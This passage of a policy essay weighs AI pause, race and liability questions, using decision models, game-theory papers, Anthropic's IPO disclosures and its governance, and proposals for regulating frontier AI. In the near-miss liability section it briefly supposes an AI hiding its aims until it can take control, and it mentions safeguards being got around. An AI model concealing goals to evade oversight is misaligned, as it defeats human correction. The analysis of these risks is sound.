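When to pause is also in dispute. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in development, when the risk is higher and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, because early knowledge protects every later system and a pause near the end leaves people living with an AI that is already dangerous. If late research is three times as productive and half the early knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, the best time to start pausing moves to about month nine. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from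 30% to 27%, so on these figures an early pause is only slightly worse even if the AI Futures Project is partly right.

Some of the protection doesn't require waiting. In the companion paper on computing power, Gan moves computing power from customers to safety while AI development keeps its original schedule. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during development, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%. Both calculations depend on companies following the rules and on assessors distinguishing safety research from work that makes AI more capable, which is often difficult.

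### How long should the firm wait?

By Gan's test, waiting one more month lowers the total risk as long as it reduces later danger by more than the danger people live through during that month. The reduction is the danger still ahead multiplied by the proportion of it that a month of work removes.

The same test works for the invented firm, with the lost benefits to society added to the cost. Suppose that, as in the first two years of waiting, safety work halves the remaining risk every two years and each year of delay costs $0.4 trillion. At first, waiting removes risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points a year. The benefits lost each year are equivalent to only 0.005 points, since 0.005% of $8,000 trillion is $0.4 trillion. The firm should wait about 12 years, until another year would remove too little risk to justify its cost.

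State risk shortens the best wait if the technology would reduce that risk. The probabilities that Shulman and Thornley use for nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to roughly 0.08% a year. If deploying the technology would immediately end both dangers, the best wait falls from 12 years to about four. That is a generous assumption, because few technologies could do so much and many people might survive either catastrophe. The firm should deploy immediately if the technology would remove a state risk of more than about 0.34% a year. It should also deploy immediately if the work done during a delay would neither make the technology safer nor teach the firm anything that could change its decision.

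## How do rivalry and politics change the existential risk?

The calculations so far assume that only one firm can deploy the technology. If a competitor can deploy it too, the firm may lose its lead by waiting, and the world may get the competitor's version instead.

Suppose the invented firm has a less careful rival whose deployment would carry a 5% existential risk, and whoever deploys first shuts the other out. If delay gives the rival a 10% chance of going first, the total risk under delay is

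(0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.95%

That risk is barely below the 1% risk of deploying now. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $4 trillion instead of $40 trillion, but this is still more than the $0.8 trillion that waiting costs. Once the rival's chance of going first reaches about 11%, waiting is no longer worth its cost.

Ordinary risks therefore count both as losses and through their effect on the chance of catastrophe. Delay costs the firm $40 billion in sales, and each percentage point added to the rival's chance of going first raises the existential risk by 0.045 points, an expected loss of $3.6 trillion.

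Abandoning the technology no longer removes the risk either. The risk would be 5% times the chance that the rival went ahead, so it is less than 0.95% only if that chance is below 19%.

All this depends on the first deployment stopping the rival from deploying its own version. If the rival would deploy anyway, the total risk is about 6% when the firm deploys now and 5.5% when it waits, so deploying now only increases the risk.

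### Cutting safety to win

The example treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, but competition can make companies careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if they think another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

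Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if µ is at least e × n. The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 1.

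| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Information about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ), extra teams can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

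The model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts. The result about information also depends on how close the race is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states have less reason to cut corners when they learn that the gap between them and their rivals is wide, and more reason when they learn that it is narrow.

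### Racing when winning is a bad bet

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

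When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12, but letting another firm win is worth −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that can't stop the others does better by trying to win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

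Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI development, but its effect on the risk depends on how many firms there are. With few competitors, extra resources may let firms pursue both speed and safety, so limiting computing power could increase the risk. A cautious public project or mergers could reduce it in some conditions. A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down.

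Gan describes this model as a static race in which each firm chooses once. It therefore can't show whether firms that watch each other could keep up their restraint over time.

### When restraint is stable

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of progress at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

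Firms can avoid all danger by "pacing", which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and if only one does, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth what it is worth in the model. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the results are:

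- Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, and permanent pacing is not stable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer to pace together, but racing is also stable because neither gains by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so constant racing is not stable.

In the middle range of effective hazard, what firms do depends on what they expect from each other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, if the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 1.5% less than it would by continuing to race. If the rival would start pacing after catching up, the leader earns more by slowing down.

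Restraint is stable in this range because firms can see and respond to each other's moves. For example, both may pace because a breach by either would lead the other to race forever. Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm can hide new models for six months and g is 0.5, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. Information about a rival's conduct can therefore help firms cooperate, even though information about its capability can tempt them to take risks.

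Restraint also has to start early, because a leader far above the safety threshold would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing. Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because firms give up less growth. But firms in the model care only about lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that is terrible for everyone else.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use this framing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that enough danger turns it into a "stag hunt", where each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. If winning is worth W, doom costs D and the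 chance of doom is p, building against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)W > pD

Restraint is therefore stable when p is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. W and D depend on the values of the people in charge. A leader who hopes that AI will prevent their own death from old age may value winning much more than their citizens do.

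### The most optimistic actor decides

A dangerous technology can go ahead even if nobody is competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but make random errors in judging a project's value. If any of them can go ahead alone, the person with the highest estimate decides. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project is worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

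Suppose the technology's true extinction risk is 2.5%, twice the break-even risk of 1.25%, and each of five firms has a 16% chance of estimating it below 1.25%. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one firm deploys, and any firm that does will have estimated the risk at less than half its true level. Real firms read much of the same research, so their errors are less independent, which makes a lone outlier less likely but a shared mistake more likely.

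When any one of several people could act alone, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that they share their reasoning, defer to the group or demand stronger evidence before doing so. In one example where two people could act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. The opposite problem arises when any one member of a group can block a project, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

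*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much progress came from people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall. But hospitals could test handwashing and drop it if it failed, while extinction can't be undone, so successes like Semmelweis's are weak evidence for letting one firm risk extinction.

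### Commercial, legal and political pressure

Commercial pressure can weaken safety work without anyone deciding to accept more danger. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it updated its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down a new flight-control system. The system relied on a single sensor at a time and contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

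AI companies face similar pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". One former employee's judgement is weaker evidence than a crash investigation. But OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's weak safeguards could lead another to weaken its own.

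Competition law can stop companies from solving this problem together. American engineers once defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could face a similar challenge, which is one reason to want legislation on the pace of AI development.

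Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because companies can also cooperate to avoid safety improvements. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. For the hypothetical firm, though, a lawful agreement that cut the rival's chance of going first from 10% to 2% would lower the total risk if the firm delays from 0.95% to 0.59%.

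An accident can also destroy trust that helps protect people from other dangers. In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine could make later dengue infections worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The Philippines had already given the vaccine to more than 800,000 children. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and a large measles outbreak followed in 2019. Measles vaccination was already falling before the scare, so the scare was not the only cause of the outbreak.

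People can also lose trust in precautions. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. Broken promises also reduce trust. If a company rewrites its safety commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026, competitors have less reason to slow down when it makes new ones.

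In the invented decision, this kind of backlash would matter far more than the cost of a recall. Suppose a recall led the government to ban the firm's product, and the rival then deployed its own version at a 5% risk. The total existential risk would be about 2% if the firm deployed now, with a 20% chance of a recall, and about 1.4% if it delayed, with a 10% chance. Delay would then be the better choice until the rival's chance of going first reached about 25%, instead of 11%.

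### "If we do not, someone worse will"

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one, so he told colleagues and helped start Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues report that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

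His reasoning depended on how fast the rival was, how careful it would be and how it would respond to restraint. The hypothetical decision shows how much the rival's caution matters.

| Existential risk if the rival goes first | Rival's chance of going first at which delay stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% |

If the rival is only as dangerous as the firm would be today, the firm should wait unless it is almost certain to lose its lead. The prospect of a rival going first is therefore a poor reason to hurry unless the rival is much more dangerous.

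For the United States and China, the best-developed estimates concern speed. The AI Futures Project judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. It also estimates that the rival would need a year to catch up, and Gan used that year as a fixed limit on delay. A later paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models how the follower catches up. The model fits the AI Futures Project's figures only if the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and its own research is 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability.

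A leader that slows down would therefore slow its rival too, by giving it less to copy. In Gan's model, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 0.9% and still finish first, after almost four years instead of 18 months. If the leader cut it to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. These figures depend on judgements about the gap between the two countries, which could be smaller. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

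There is much less evidence about how careful Chinese developers would be. Gan assumes that the follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, but this is not a measurement of China. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping recently mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. Public statements like these don't show how safe a system would be, whether it is Chinese or American. None of this supports the claim that a Chinese deployment would be five times as dangerous.

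How China would respond to American restraint is unknown. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not require either country to slow its development of AI. A rival may also promise restraint and break the promise. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme.

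Still, one country's restraint may reduce the risk even if its rival keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and to 27% if both do. But the scenario assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%.

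The timing of restraint also matters. In Gan's model, a monthly risk cap that applies only to the leader lowers the leader's own risk but raises the global risk. The cap slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and match a very powerful system.

A pause by both countries needs more monitoring as time passes, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats could catch up faster. The time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter one, since cheating would then be worth (0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2), or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed would cost more than cooperation is worth.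 Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the dates.

### Who gains from the argument

Counting only ordinary risks, the invented firm would be $40 billion better off if it deployed now. Its managers could present this as the safer choice just by claiming that the rival has a 12% chance of going first instead of 10%, and nobody could prove them wrong. Governments and armed forces can also gain from such claims. In the late 1950s, US Air Force officials who wanted more missiles warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

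Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, argue that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the benefits to the winner and neglects the alternatives. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a related bias in two essays on AGI, one of them by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both essays make the companies building AGI seem indispensable, though neither mentions competitors or revenue. According to the paper, they treat each risk as a reason to slow down rather than stop.

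A self-interested argument can still be true. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but it did so in 1949. Rivals can also use the argument against each other, each pointing to the other's haste as proof.

How people respond to a proposed limit on both sides is better evidence of their motives than what they say about their rival. Someone who sincerely fears a more dangerous rival should welcome inspections and limits that bind both sides, since these would remove the reason to hurry. Supporting such limits doesn't prove selflessness, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, common rules can also serve the firms' own interests. But a company that cites a dangerous rival while opposing any enforceable limit on both of them gives others good reason to doubt its argument.

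## Who bears the risk, and who decides?

The invented firm would prefer to deploy now even if it had no rival. Before counting the risk of extinction, waiting would leave it $40 billion worse off, even after the saving on recalls. Waiting would also cut that risk from 1% to 0.5%, but the firm can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the cut saves it an expected loss of only $2.5 billion. Deploying now therefore leaves the firm $37.5 billion better off, although waiting would be worth $39.2 trillion to society.

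The table shows how far apart the two calculations are, assuming that delay always halves the risk.

| Extinction risk if the firm deploys now | Expected loss that delay avoids for the firm | Expected loss that delay avoids for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $0.05 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $40 trillion |
| 10% | $25 billion | $400 trillion |
| 16% | $40 billion | $640 trillion |

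Society gains from delay once the risk passes 0.02%, but the firm gains only once it passes 16%. If the risk is between those two figures, a firm that follows its financial interest will deploy too early.

Shareholders would die too, but the firm's calculation leaves out the value of their lives. Someone with $10,000 of shares loses about $750 if the firm waits, but waiting also halves their 1% risk of death, which is worth $5,000 if their life is valued at $1 million. At that value, waiting leaves only people with more than about $67,000 in shares worse off. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, the threshold rises to about $950,000. Small shareholders would therefore be better off if the firm waited, but votes are normally proportional to shares, and directors usually treat shareholders as investors rather than as people who might die.

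### Why damages don't deter the worst case

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. This helps companies raise money, because people can invest in a risky venture without risking their homes. It also leaves other people with the largest losses. Suppose a company worth about $500 billion developed a technology that caused a pandemic, and the pandemic did $16 trillion of damage, roughly what Covid-19 cost the United States. If the victims took everything the company owned, they would recover about 3% of their losses. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it might owe. This company would have no more financial reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one.

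Making shareholders liable without limit would help deter companies from causing a pandemic, since many shareholders have other assets that could be used to pay damages. It would not help deter them from causing extinction, which would leave no one to sue and no courts to hear the case.

### Extinction in a share prospectus

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its first public version on 26 October 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 pages out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The length alone shows little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words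 of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

In an unusual passage of its SEC filing, reproduced in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around some of them.

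The risk factors also cover staff departures, new regulations and a dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors need to know about the dispute because Anthropic could lose customers over it.

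Extinction appears in the prospectus for the same reason. Disclosure lets investors judge what could reduce the value of their shares and makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them. Anthropic wrote, for example, that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation and so "adversely affect our business". Harm to people who own no shares matters in such a document only if it hurts the company. A prospectus also doesn't have to weigh the danger against the technology's benefits or justify going ahead.

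A precaution can also count as a risk to investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that extra safety testing could weaken its position against competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The invented firm would still deploy immediately if that chance were 10%.

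According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), investors still bought nearly $120 billion of Anthropic shares in November, at $83 each. This is poor evidence that they thought the danger was small. A buyer who believed in a 10% chance of extinction should pay only about 10% less for a share, because the share is all the buyer can lose as an investor. Nobody can make money by betting on extinction, so the share price can't combine people's knowledge of this risk as it does for ordinary risks.

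### A trust and seven founders

Anthropic has tried to limit investors' power over its decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public good. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. Twitter's directors would have had a duty to accept such a high offer even if they had thought Musk unsuitable, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price.

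But the directors have wide discretion over what counts as a public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, so other people whose lives are at risk can't go to court over it.

Anthropic's voting rules matter more. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, holds another special share and elects four of the seven directors. The founders' vote decides the other three, so ordinary shareholders can't choose any. Zinner notes that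 the trustees appoint their own successors. When the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as an old defence against hostile takeovers.

It is unclear how independent the trust is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop some company decisions, while Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the share sale, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust, but noted that the trust's own agreement was not public.

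If the invented firm had this structure, its directors could give up $37.5 billion without shareholders voting them out, but nothing would oblige them to. Waiting would still cost just as much, and a company with large bills needs income whoever elects its board. According to Zinner, Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026.

A little evidence suggests that restraint is possible. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading can't show that investors would accept a two-year delay, though, and the company still made the decision itself.

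### Making the firm pay in advance

Governments could change the firm's calculation by making it pay for accidents that people survive. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when AI causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose such a near miss would cost the invented firm its entire $500 billion value, and that waiting halves the chance of one. The firm would then wait if deploying immediately carried more than a 15% chance of a near miss, because halving that risk would save it more than $37.5 billion on average. If the chance were lower, the firm would deploy immediately, even though a near miss would bankrupt it.

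Near-miss liability looks more useful against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, where smaller incidents are likely to come first, than against a sudden loss of control. If an AI hid its aims until it could take control, courts would have no earlier accident to punish. Near-miss liability would also give companies more reason to conceal accidents, though a duty to report them, with protection for employees who do so, would make that harder. Judges would have to guess how much worse each accident could have been.

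If the firm had to pay a charge before deployment, it would pay whether or not an accident followed. At $75 billion for each percentage point of extinction risk, it would owe $75 billion if it deployed now, when the risk is one point, and $37.5 billion if it waited two years, when the risk is half a point. The $37.5 billion difference equals what it gains by not waiting, so any higher rate would make it wait. The $75 billion rate is less than a thousandth of the $80 trillion that society expects to lose from each point of risk. Unfortunately, the charge requires an official estimate of the risk, and the firm would save $7.5 billion for every tenth of a point that its lawyers argued away.

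Compulsory insurance also makes companies pay in advance, and it leaves insurers to estimate the risk. A post published by LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to consider their benefit, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI companies might pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

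American nuclear operators cover the cost of an accident only up to a limit, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Each reactor's operator must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost more than ten times that total.

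AI could cause even larger losses. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Many insurers are already moving to exclude AI damage from company policies, and American state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). If governments made cover for AI damage compulsory while nobody sold it, they would in effect ban the technology, whether or not its benefits justified the risk.

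Insurers may return once they have more data. According to Semafor, they lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s, then raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and built better models. The same could happen with ordinary AI accidents, but not with extinction, because an insurer that will never receive the claim has no reason to charge for it. Even if an insurer did charge, a fair premium for the hypothetical firm's 1% risk would be $80 trillion, 160 times the firm's value.

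### Outside evaluators

Courts, insurers and governments need to know how dangerous a system is, but its developer usually knows the most. Outside evaluators working inside the company could narrow this gap. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Amodei has called on other companies to do the same.

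Evaluators who can publish make it harder for a company to hide a danger or argue down an estimate. But Anthropic chose to give them access, and a company under pressure could end that access unless a law requires it. Evaluators also can't stop a launch by themselves. If they published a 1% estimate for the invented firm, the firm would still be $37.5 billion better off deploying now, unless customers, courts or officials acted on the report.

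### The power to stop a launch

A government that can forbid a launch doesn't have to make safety profitable. It could order the hypothetical firm to wait, and society would gain $39.2 trillion on average. The difficulty is ensuring that the government uses this power only when the danger justifies it.

The United States already has some of this power, in an untidy form. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is officially voluntary. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* calls it a modest step, far short of the coordination that Anthropic says the world needs. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't allow them back until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare,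 a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the reviews worked.

A review of this kind can therefore be too weak, because a careless company might decline to take part, and too arbitrary, because officials can stop a careful company for reasons that nobody outside can check. The Pentagon dispute adds to the worry, because the government that judges Anthropic's models also wants to use them in ways the company has refused. A law could deal with part of this problem by setting out the grounds for stopping a model, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal.

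In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined such a law for leading AI companies. It has five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would apply to using AI to build better AI.
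- The government would help to set the overall pace, with power to block risky training.

The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. If safety work halves the risk every two years, as in the earlier example, a 90-day wait would lower the invented firm's risk from 1% to about 0.92%, and a 14-day wait to about 0.99%. Either wait would be worth more to society than it cost, but both are much shorter than two years. Real waits would apply to one model after another, so their effects could add up.

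Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, since the danger depends on how carefully people build it. He is right that care affects the danger, which is why delay helps in the invented decision. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise leaves the judgement to a company that would lose a great deal by stopping.

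Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before they passed each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, companies could stay within the limits while their models became more dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify who would judge the safeguards. If the companies judged their own, they would have the same conflict of interest as the invented firm.

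*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Insurance Business reports that rivals and White House officials have described Anthropic's warnings as a way to slow its competitors. A leading company could gain from rules that are expensive to follow, since it can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a newcomer can. Limiting the rules to the most powerful models would reduce that advantage, because the rules would then apply first to the leading companies.

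The accusation also doesn't settle whether the rules would work. If a law made every company wait, the hypothetical firm would lose fewer sales to its rival. It might therefore support the law out of self-interest, and society would still gain. Critics can test for capture by checking details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether the proposer's own next model would have to wait. Amodei's outline leaves much of this for Congress to decide, and Parekh notes that both houses will change hands in January 2027.

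### Who should consent?

Even a well-run regulator would accept a risk on behalf of billions of people without asking them. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that too few people already have too much influence over how the world deals with existential risk. They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the beliefs that technology should carry people beyond present human limits, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

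Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs affect even the definition of the danger. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach advanced technology. If people lived well and fairly for a billion years without major new inventions, that would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find that strange. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. Judging actions by their effect on total well-being is just one version of consequentialism.

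Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual view may be true, but they argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to let a small group with similar opinions decide for everyone. They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the question of what makes extinction bad. They also want a much wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking, through public deliberation as well as surveys.

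The argument for a public vote is strongest when a decision depends on values. In the invented example, the choice between delay and abandonment depends on what a life is worth, how much future people count and how cautious to be. Engineers, company founders and philosophers have no special authority on these questions. The case for delay over immediate deployment depends much less on values, so a public vote on that question would add less.

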